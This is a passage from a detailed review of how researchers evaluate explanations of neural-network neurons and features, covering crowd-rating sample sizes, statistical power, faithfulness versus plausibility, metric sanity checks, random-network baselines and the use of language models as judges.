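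Some neurons are hard for any method to describe. One ResNet-50 neuron in the study responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept can fit it well. If only one method has to explain that neuron, its average suffers. If both do, much of the effect cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The variance of the difference for each neuron is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across neurons. The number of neurons therefore falls by a factor of $1-r$:

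| True difference | Separate samples (neurons per method) | Same neurons, $r = 0.5$ | Same neurons, $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,570 | 780 | 310 |
| 0.02 | 390 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.03 | 170 | 90 | 35 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 50 | 20 |

At $r = 0.5$, detecting a difference of 0.02 would cost about $850 instead of $1,700.

Oikarinen and colleagues had the data for a paired comparison, since all five methods explained the same neurons, but their final version used a significance test for independent samples. Based on the published averages and standard errors, Linear Explanations' flat-prior lead over CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 would be significant in a paired test if the two methods' scores had a correlation of about 0.3 or more. That seems plausible for two descriptions of the same neuron. On the transformer, the correlation would have to exceed 0.95, so a paired test probably wouldn't help.

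The same reasoning applies to workers. If each worker judges explanations from every method in random order, a careless worker lowers every method's score instead of just one. Workers would still differ in how much they favour a method, and reducing the effect of those differences requires more workers.

### More items or more raters per item?

A fixed number of ratings estimates a simple average most precisely when researchers spread it over as many items as possible, because moving ratings to new items shrinks the terms for items and leaves the error term unchanged. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one human rating per document ranked systems more stably than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found that spreading votes over more items worked better in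 all 15 of its simulated comparisons, 14 of them significantly. In its three datasets, a first extra vote on an item improved predictions roughly two and a half to three times as much as a second.

A correlation score is different because labelling errors also pull it towards zero, and adding images doesn't correct that. This helps explain the cost curves in the neuron study, which plot the error in a single neuron's score against the money spent on it. On a small budget, chance variation between images matters most, so one or two raters per image work best. A larger budget reduces that variation but not the pull towards zero, so extra raters become worthwhile. In the first version, with about $0.70 per explanation, one rater was enough with SigLIP's prior and two were best with the flat prior. In the final version, with about $2.20, three raters were among the best choices for both priors.

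Those curves are for scoring one neuron accurately. A researcher who wants a method's average score may do better by rating fewer images per neuron and covering more neurons. If measurement error causes a sixth of the variance, halving the images per neuron and doubling the neurons would cut the standard error from 0.010 to about 0.008 with the same number of ratings. But each new neuron also needs an explanation, and MAIA's explanations cost about $65 per 100 neurons on ResNet-50. With very few images, the correlation also becomes unstable.

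The best split between items and raters per item also depends on how researchers turn ratings into a score. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons between two models on subjective questions, such as how toxic a comment is. One measure was the average distance between a model's rating and the human average for the same item. Noise in the human average changes that distance directly, so extra raters helped more than extra items. Even with 1,000 items, the simulations needed at least 25 raters per item. Another measure counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average. Extra items helped more with this measure, because small changes in the human average rarely changed which model was closer.

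#### When a second label is worth buying

In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) compared relabelling old items with labelling new ones for training data. They randomly flipped some of the known labels in 12 datasets and measured the accuracy of classifiers trained on the result. When each label had a 60% chance of being right, relabelling 100 mushrooms improved a classifier of edible and poisonous mushrooms more than adding newly labelled ones. Adding new ones worked better when labels were 80% accurate and the training set started with 50 mushrooms.

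The choice between new items and repeated labels also depends on what each costs. When a new item cost three times as much as a label, and labels were 60% accurate, buying five labels per item beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Images from an existing dataset cost almost nothing to obtain, which favours labelling new images over buying repeated labels. A neuron whose explanation is expensive to produce is more like the costly items in this experiment.

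Sheng and colleagues got higher accuracy from the same budget by choosing which items to relabel. Average accuracy was 73.7% when every item received the same number of labels, and 79.5% when relabelling targeted items where both the votes and the classifier were uncertain. Picking the items with the most evenly split votes worked badly in the long run, because the procedure kept relabelling a few items and never returned to those whose labellers had all agreed on a wrong answer.

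These results don't apply directly to scoring explanations, because a classifier can learn a pattern despite some wrong labels, while a correlation score shrinks with every added error. The simulated mistakes were also independent, but real workers' mistakes may not be.

### How large are studies in practice?

Card and colleagues reviewed human evaluations at EMNLP 2019, a major language-processing conference. Among experiments that used rating scales, 69% tested 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. They estimate that this design can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a 0–1 scale, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions beat random ones by 0.96 points, but two reasonable explanation methods will often differ by much less.

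More recent reviews of explanation research also found many small studies, though they count participants instead of items. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 user studies with between 3 and 680 participants. The average was 95, and 81 had fewer than 100. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. Of the purely quantitative studies it reviewed, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, and only six of those acknowledged the sample size as a limitation.

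Precision depends on both the number of participants and the number of judgments each one makes. Thirty people who each judge 100 explanations provide much more information than thirty who judge one each, though less than 3,000 who judge one each. Low precision is most clearly a problem when groups are small and each person gives one answer. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), 96 people rated an AI agent after receiving no explanations, placebo explanations or explanations they could act on. The three groups had 29, 32 and 35 members, and their ratings did not differ significantly.

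*Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested three conditions for each of two types of explanation. The researchers calculated in advance that they needed about 53 people per condition, or 318 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, in which the standard deviation of the group averages is a quarter of the standard deviation within groups. They kept 316 valid responses. With 96 people in three groups, the chance of detecting an effect of that size is only a little over half. The lack of a significant difference in the smaller study is therefore weak evidence that the kinds of explanation work equally well.

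### What a study should report

Readers often can't do these calculations because papers omit the basic numbers. Of the experiments that Card and colleagues reviewed, 34% were reported without the number of ratings per item and 28% without the number of workers. The problem persists in explanation research, where Suh and colleagues found that 13 of 128 papers with a human study did not report how many people took part.

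To judge how precise a comparison of explanation methods is, a reader needs:

- the number of neurons, images per neuron, raters per image and different workers, and how many ratings the busiest workers gave
- how the researchers chose the neurons and images, and whether every method explained the same neurons
- the standard error of the difference between methods, as well as of each average, and whether it accounts for workers who rated many items
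- how many workers and ratings the researchers excluded, and why
- the smallest difference the study was designed to detect, and the statistical test the researchers chose before collecting data

A standard error calculated from the spread of scores across neurons already includes most of the noise from images and individual ratings. It can still be too small if the same workers judged many neurons, because each worker's habits affect the scores of all the neurons they judged.

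Publishing each method's score on each neuron would let anyone run a paired test. To check the effect of shared workers, readers also need the individual ratings with an anonymous identifier for each worker, which Pandita and colleagues say evaluation datasets usually lack.

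## Can crowdworkers agree and still say nothing true of the model?

A study can be wrong about the model even if it recruits enough workers, covers enough neurons and gets nearly unanimous answers. In many crowd tasks, workers see an explanation and some inputs but none of what the network computed, so they may agree only because the explanation sounds right.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

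Suppose a classifier labels the film review "A dull, lifeless story. Read more" as negative. Most of the negative reviews in its training data came from a website that ends every review with "Read more", and the classifier responds only to that phrase. If an explanation method highlights "dull", every rater will probably approve, because "dull" is an obvious reason to call a review negative. But deleting the word wouldn't change the classifier's output. A method that highlighted "Read more" would be faithful, but raters would probably mark it down.

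Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness, because they would already have to know how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. They also object to scoring faithfulness against answers people supplied, because those answers reflect what a model should use. When a model is wrong, a faithful explanation has to show what caused the error.

Researchers can test faithfulness without raters by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the output changes. But this test assumes that each word contributes independently. If a classifier reacts to either "dull" or "lifeless", deleting one of them changes nothing, even though the model uses both.

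Some crowd studies that appear to test the model mostly measure plausibility. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods that score each word's importance to a model. Workers saw only the 5 to 40 highest-scoring words of a film review, with dots in place of the rest, and guessed whether the review was positive or negative. Integrated Gradients did best, with a weighted accuracy of 82.3%. LIME scored 39.0%, slightly below the 42.9% for randomly chosen words.

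The correct answer in this task was the review's true label, so a method did well if it picked words that showed people the review's sentiment. LIME may have chosen words badly, or the model may have relied on words that mean little to people, and we can't tell which from the workers' guesses.

### Rating only the strongest activations

Neuron descriptions can mislead raters in a similar way. In the earlier lizard example, raters who saw only top-activating inputs approved the description "animal", although the neuron ignored dogs and birds. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a description as a prediction that the neuron activates on inputs that fit it and no others, and compares how well different measures detect a wrong prediction.

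The paper gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both, divided by the number that do at least one. The last column adds the correlation score for the same pictures:

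| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined, since every picture fits |

The usual crowd test measures only recall, so when the correct label is "pet", the label "animal" gets the same perfect score. Precision has the opposite fault, because "dog" and "cat" score as highly as "pet".

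#### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests of the measures. Both start with the correct concept labels for a neuron. The Missing Labels Test removes about half of the yes labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds yes labels at random until there are about twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases.

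The researchers tested 18 measures on units from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a measure's score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every test. Only five clearly passed. The table shows how often the score fell for real units:

| Measure | After removing labels | After adding labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails |
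| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fails |
| Correlation on top-activating and random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fails |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Correlation on uniformly sampled inputs | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Passes |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | Passes |
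| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |

AUC is the chance that an input that activates the neuron fits the description better than an input that doesn't activate it. According to the paper, the two-image prediction task of Zimmermann and colleagues is close to this measure.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to exactly the 500 lizard photographs in a set of 50,000, and a description fits those and 500 others. The description is wrong about half the photographs it covers, but its accuracy is 99% and its AUC is 0.995. Its IoU is only 0.5, and its correlation is 0.70.

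A second comparison used neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 means every correct description outscored every wrong one, correlation averaged 0.88 and recall 0.67. Correlation fell to 0.66 when half the inputs were top-activating and half random.

That mixture is a common shortcut for scoring language-model features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recalculated its scores with random text alone and got significantly lower results, although its features still scored higher than the alternatives. The random-only scores are probably somewhat too low, because a small random sample contains few strong activations.

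Passing both checks is a minimum requirement for a measure, and the checks used dataset labels rather than crowd labels. Crowd errors can make even a measure that passes favor broad descriptions again. In the earlier example of a unit that responds mainly to lizards, random labelling errors made "reptile" score higher than "lizard" on correlation.

### One neuron, several meanings

A description can also fit a neuron's top-activating inputs in one dataset and fail in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked up the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. The sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

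To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained a neuron's top-activating sentences and others were random. A third group came from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons in the layer. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
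|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top activations of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators usually agreed that a neuron's top sentences had something in common, but they also usually agreed on this for directions that nobody had reason to think meaningful. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

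Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten that lie furthest in almost any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the topic changes with the dataset. The annotators may therefore have described a real cluster of sentences, but that cluster doesn't show what the neuron responds to in general.

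Some directions do keep their meaning across datasets. Within a single dataset, about a quarter of the pairings between a neuron and a common word showed a steady trend, in which the word became more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets, but this is still far more than chance would produce.

Testing on varied text makes the illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used top-activating prompts from at least two parts of a large mixed collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could remain if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

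### Features of untrained networks

A more drastic check is to score features from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

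Many features of the random networks responded to a single word. One responded to "trainers", whether it meant shoes or people, and another to "papers", whether abrasive papers or a student's. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, which the autoencoder can pick out. When Heap and colleagues replaced the words' representations with new random noise each time a word appeared, scores fell to near chance. Features in the later layers of trained networks more often responded to several words with related meanings, but the average score didn't show this difference.

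The description "papers" is accurate for such a feature, but a high score doesn't show that the network had learned a concept. The raters in this study were language models, so the results don't directly show what crowdworkers would do, but people would presumably also notice a word that appears in every example.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within 37 degrees of its random starting point, which still left considerable room for learning. This version's descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. In a stricter version, where random weights fixed what activated each feature, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

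The scoring may hide some of the difference. For each feature, a language model classified 50 texts that activated it and 50 random ones that didn't. Suppose a feature activates on 0.1% of texts, and its description fits those and another 1.9%. The description would be wrong about 19 of every 20 texts it fits, but it would cause only about one error among the 50 random texts, for a score of 0.99.

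Other methods do separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features directly in the dimensions of three language models. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and random versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68. An open-ended search of the random versions found only one feature in 600 attempts, and its words had no common meaning. The problem that Heap and colleagues found therefore depends on the method and the score. Researchers can check for it with little extra work by running the same procedure on a random network.

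### When ratings don't predict performance

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an explanation that seems plausible is enough to help people make decisions. In two experiments on MTurk, participants saw 24 pictures of meals. For each meal, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained half its answers with four pictures of similar meals and the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

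In the first experiment, 183 people saw the AI's explanations and had to predict its answers. This is a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendations and its explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
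| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

In the proxy task, people preferred the similar meals, but in the real task they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. A researcher who had run only the proxy task would have predicted users' preference wrongly. In the real task, people caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar meals, though they preferred the ingredient lists. When the AI was right, the two kinds of explanation worked about equally well.

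Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, while people making their own decisions could follow the AI without that effort. Each participant saw only about three AI errors with each kind of explanation, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

In the real task, people were 46% accurate without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. Always following the AI would have given 75%, so the explanations helped people but didn't make them more accurate than the AI alone.

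### When human understanding is the aim

None of this makes human judgments irrelevant. Zimmermann and colleagues call interpretability a human-centric attribute, and whether people understand something is a question that only people's responses can answer. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, measure understanding by how quickly and accurately people reproduce a model's decisions:

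$$\text{ITR} = \frac{I(\text{human answers};\ \text{model outputs})}{t}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much the human answers reveal about the model's outputs, and $t$ is the average response time. In their crowd experiments, explanations more than doubled productivity. They also calculate the same rate with the true labels in place of the model's outputs. People whose answers follow the model more closely than the truth are probably trusting it too much.

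This defence works for claims about people, such as that readers find a topic coherent or that doctors catch more errors when they see an explanation. For claims about performance, researchers should measure the performance, since participants in Buçinca's experiments preferred explanations that led to worse performance. The defence doesn't work for claims about a model, such as that a neuron detects lizards or that the model relied on a particular word.

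Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more, so they make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflects how the system reached its answer. A company could reasonably use this system to help its staff, but a judge who took the highlights as the reasons for a prediction about a defendant would be misled.

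Tasks in which people predict a model's output fall somewhere in between, because the model itself supplies the right answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's utility as the gain in people's accuracy on new cases:

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

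A gain shows that the explanation carries information about the output, but the explanation may still misidentify the cause. In the film-review example, highlighting "dull" would help workers predict a negative label, although the classifier responded only to "Read more". In a harder version of the task, workers would predict what the classifier will do if someone deletes the highlighted word. Workers who believed the explanation would wrongly expect the label to change.

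## Can automated judges replace or correct the crowd?

Researchers can replace crowdworkers with a model that labels images, reads explanations or predicts what people would answer. This costs far less and avoids careless clicks. But a model repeats its systematic mistakes on every item, and the explanation method it is judging may make the same ones.

### Models that label concepts or predict activations

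The image model SigLIP can supply all the concept labels for a correlation score, rather than only a prior to combine with the crowd's votes. Oikarinen and colleagues ran SigLIP on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. They could then score any description with little extra computation, including descriptions that combine several concepts. A crowd would have to label each of those concepts separately. On ResNet-50, Linear Explanations scored 0.377 with an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron, compared with 0.241 when it used only one.

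Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced a similar method for language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a description of a neuron in the older model GPT-2, then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a new text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

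Many researchers now use a simpler test called detection, in which the judge only says which texts activate a feature. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, GPT-4o mini reads a description of a feature and 14 texts. Two of the texts activate the feature most strongly, two more come from a sample that favours strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the judge's accuracy. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that rejects all 14 texts scores 71%, so a score of 0.7 is weak evidence that the description is accurate.

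### Predicting what people would answer

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), automated the two-image prediction task, in which workers choose which of two new images activates a unit more. Their Machine Interpretability Score replaces the worker with DreamSim, a model of how similar two pictures look to people:

1. Take the image that really does activate the unit more. Subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating reference images from its average similarity to the strongly activating ones. Call the result $\Delta_+$.
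2. Do the same for the other image to get $\Delta_-$.
3. Convert the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)}}$$

4. Average this probability over 20 pairs of images.

Suppose the correct image has a similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating images and 0.30 to the others, while the wrong image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then $\Delta_+$ is 0.30 and $\Delta_-$ is −0.10. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability $p$ rises. If it were 6, $p$ would be 0.92.

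The automated score predicts human scores very well, with a correlation of 0.98 for averages over whole networks and 0.80 for single units. The researchers estimate that the single-unit correlation could be at most 0.82, because having only about 30 human answers per unit makes the human scores noisy.

The researchers also tested predictions for units that nobody had rated. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 units with the highest automated scores and the 42 with the lowest, then had 236 MTurk workers do the task. Workers did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with existing data, because the researchers made the predictions before collecting the workers' responses.

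The score still depends on earlier human judgments, because DreamSim was trained to match people's similarity ratings and Zimmermann and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using human scores for 5% of the rated units. The score also shares the task's limits. Even a network with random weights scores above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour.

Automation made much larger comparisons possible. The researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to be less interpretable, with a correlation of −0.54. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people, found no correlation between interpretability and performance. But it compared only six models, so a correlation would have to be stronger than 0.81 to be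 statistically significant. It also tested sparse autoencoder features instead of the networks' own units, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

A computed measure's agreement with human judgments can depend on the image model it uses. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports correlations above 0.74 between people's judgments and its measures of properties such as clarity. It also reports that newer and stronger versions of the image model CLIP agreed better with people on how similar two concepts are.

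### Is SigLIP more accurate than the crowd?

Oikarinen and colleagues also used their pilot, in which ImageNet's labels served as the right answers, to test SigLIP without any workers. The most accurate approach depended on how many ratings the researchers could afford:

| Ratings per neuron and explanation | Most accurate approach |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | SigLIP alone |
| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrid (crowd votes combined with SigLIP's prior) |
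| Over 1,000 | Crowd alone |

SigLIP alone was about as accurate as the crowd alone with 800 ratings. The researchers use both "samples" and "human evaluations" for these counts, so a sample is almost certainly one worker's rating of one image.

The main study collected 540 ratings per explanation, three for each of 180 images. By the pilot's figures, that was enough for hybrid scores to beat SigLIP, but not for crowd-only scores. (If "samples" meant images, 180 would fall even further short of 800.) Collecting 1,000 ratings would have cost $4 per explanation instead of $2.16.

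The project page for *Beyond Top Activations* says that SigLIP's error is only about 15% higher than the human study's, but still calls human evaluation the "gold standard". The study's hybrid scores, which combined crowd ratings with SigLIP, had an expected error of about 20%, so SigLIP's would be about 23%. The crowd-only scores had an expected error of 25%, so the human study was more accurate than SigLIP alone only when it used the hybrid scores.

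These errors apply to the score of a single neuron. When researchers average a method's scores over 100 neurons, the workers' random errors partly cancel out, but if SigLIP tends to score one method's descriptions too high, averaging doesn't remove that bias. Crowd-only scores may therefore be more useful for comparing methods than the 800-rating figure suggests.

### Does the test favour SigLIP?

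The pilot was probably an easy test for SigLIP because it used clear ImageNet concepts. In one simulation, SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly for 1,059 of 2,048 neurons, but little better than chance for 217, so a score from SigLIP alone would be almost worthless for those 217. Descriptions such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" may also be harder for SigLIP than animal names. The crowd also agreed less on real descriptions than in the pilot, so we can't tell whether SigLIP or the crowd lost more accuracy.

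SigLIP also influenced most stages of the main study, including the choice of methods and images, the hybrid scores, and the winning method's descriptions.

The first version of *Beyond Top Activations* treats the similar rankings from SigLIP and the human study as evidence that SigLIP is reliable. In the final version, SigLIP and the crowd-only scores (with the flat prior) agree on the top two methods for both networks. On the transformer, however, SigLIP ranks the other three MAIA, INVERT, DnD, and the crowd ranks them in the reverse order. The differences in the crowd's scores are small enough to be chance, so the disagreement doesn't show that SigLIP is wrong. The hybrid scores give the same order as SigLIP, but they aren't independent support because SigLIP contributed to them.

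The researchers also scored a version of Linear Explanations built from labels instead of SigLIP, which gives a rough test of circularity. These are the scores from SigLIP alone:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Transformer | Judged by the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, built with SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.297 | Yes |
| Linear Explanations, built from labels | 0.179 | 0.270 | No |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | Yes |
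| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | Yes |
| DnD | 0.153 | 0.105 | Yes |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | Yes |

On ResNet-50, the label-based version scores below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, so Linear Explanations' first place depends on using SigLIP. On the transformer, the label-based version still beats every other method by a wide margin, so shared mistakes can't explain the whole lead. The two versions may also choose from different sets of concepts, and a better set would be a real advantage. Having workers judge both versions would help show whether the SigLIP version's descriptions are better or merely suit SigLIP.

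### Language models as raters of explanations

In the study by Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT's ratings of written explanations cost $2 and trained students' ratings cost $450. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the dataset and which quality was rated, and was generally weaker for clarity than for informativeness.

ChatGPT matched people best when it only had to separate low-quality explanations from high-quality ones, with F1 scores from 0.85 to 1. But some of these scores were close to the study's baseline. On explanations of hateful posts, ChatGPT scored 0.97 for informativeness and 0.95 for clarity, while the baseline scored 0.96 on both. Most of those explanations had high ratings, so there were few low-quality ones to identify.

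ChatGPT did worse on finer scales. For explanations from e-SNLI, its F1 score for informativeness fell from 0.88 with two levels to 0.64 with three, and the researchers report that it struggled with the full seven-point scale. It did better when it compared two explanations directly. Absolute ratings from this model could therefore help filter out bad explanations, but would be poor for comparing two good methods. The model was a version of GPT-3.5 from May 2023, far weaker than current models.

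Later studies tested newer models as judges on tasks closer to interpretability research, and most found that the models agreed well with people. In *From Input to Output*, an automated score's pass-or-fail verdicts matched one researcher's on 38 of 40 feature explanations and the other's on 37, about as often as the two researchers matched each other. *RouterInterp* (2026), which explains how a language model routes words to its specialised parts, found no significant difference between how well people agreed with a model judge and how well they agreed with each other, though the comparison was small.

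Language models agreed less with people when the question was less clear-cut. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) asked people and language models to judge explanations of circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. Kappa between people and models was 0.86 for whether the explanation named the right task and 0.75 for the quality of its descriptions. It was 0.48 for whether the plan to test the explanation was sound. People also agreed less with each other on that question.

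High agreement on individual answers can hide differences in the final scores. For *C²R* (2026), three people recruited at a university predicted which texts would activate 30 features, and GPT-5 mini gave the same answer 97.3% of the time. But the scores calculated from those answers had a correlation of only 0.74. If most texts don't activate a feature, two judges can agree on nearly all of them and still differ on the few that separate a good description from a bad one.

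Models may also agree with each other because they make the same mistakes. In the intruder task of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, where the judge looks for the one text that doesn't activate a feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.84 with human scores and at 0.91 with those of another model, QwQ 32B. This is only weak evidence of shared mistakes, because people judged 10 to 20 prompts per feature and the models judged 100, so noise in the human scores could explain the difference.

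#### What "as good as a human" means

Some papers use a formal test to justify replacing human judges with a model. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used the alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues introduced in 2025. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining people about as well as that person did. The model passed against all three graduate students on 100 features. But the test included an allowance of 0.15 in the model's favour because the students' work was expensive, so passing doesn't show that the model was as good as the students.

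Even without such an allowance, agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other is a modest standard for a model. If two workers are each wrong 23% of the time and all errors are independent, a model that meets this standard would also be wrong 23% of the time, which is worse than a majority vote of three such workers. A model that was always right would agree with each worker 77% of the time. If the model and the workers make the same mistakes, their agreement will make both look more accurate than they are.

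In the studies that describe their human raters, most raters were students, researchers or others recruited at universities. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model is better than a typical crowdworker, although crowdworkers' low agreement in other studies makes it plausible that a model is better.

### Correcting many automated labels with a few human ones

Researchers don't have to choose between a large automated sample and a small human one. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the model's average error from items that people have also judged, then subtracts that error from the model's result on all the items. For an average, the estimate is

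$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-y_j)$$

Here $f$ is the model's answer, $y$ is the human answer, $N$ is the number of items that only the model judged, and $n$ is the number that both judged.

Suppose a language model judges 10,000 explanations and accepts 70%. People then judge another 200, chosen at random, that the model has also judged:

| | People accept | People reject |
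|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 114 | 30 |
| Model rejects | 6 | 50 |

The model accepts 144 of the 200 (72%) and people accept 120 (60%), so the model overestimates the acceptance rate by 12 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 70% − 12%, or 58%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The 200 human judgments alone would give 60%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. In this example, adding the model's judgments reduces the standard error about as much as adding 80 human judgments would.

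The benefit grows with the model's accuracy. If the model and the humans disagreed on ten of the 200 explanations, the standard error would fall to about 1.6 points. Without the model, reaching that precision would take nearly 900 human judgments. A very inaccurate model can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human sample alone. A later version, PPI++, reduces this risk by giving the model's answers less weight when they predict human answers poorly.

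This approach could also reduce the circularity in the neuron study. In the study's hybrid method, three votes often can't overcome a confident mistake by SigLIP. Prediction-powered inference would instead measure SigLIP's errors against human labels and subtract them, even if Linear Explanations shared those errors. This would work only if the researchers chose the images at random, or with known probabilities, and the human labels were correct.

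#### Correcting the order instead of the average

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use people for comparisons and a model for the scale. Their reasoning is that people are usually better at saying which of two items is better than at giving each a number. The first step combines the comparisons into one ranking and estimates how reliable each person is:

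$$P(\text{person } u \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = F\big(\gamma_u(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the quality of item $i$, $\gamma_u$ is the reliability of person $u$, and $F$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With a logistic curve and a quality difference of 1, a person with a reliability of 2 picks the better item 88% of the time, compared with 62% for a person with a reliability of 0.5.

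The second step changes the model's scores as little as possible to make them follow the human ranking. Suppose people rank four explanations A, B, C and D from worst to best, and a model scores them 2, 5, 3 and 7. B and C are in the wrong order, so both get the average of their two scores, and the final scores are 2, 4, 4 and 7.

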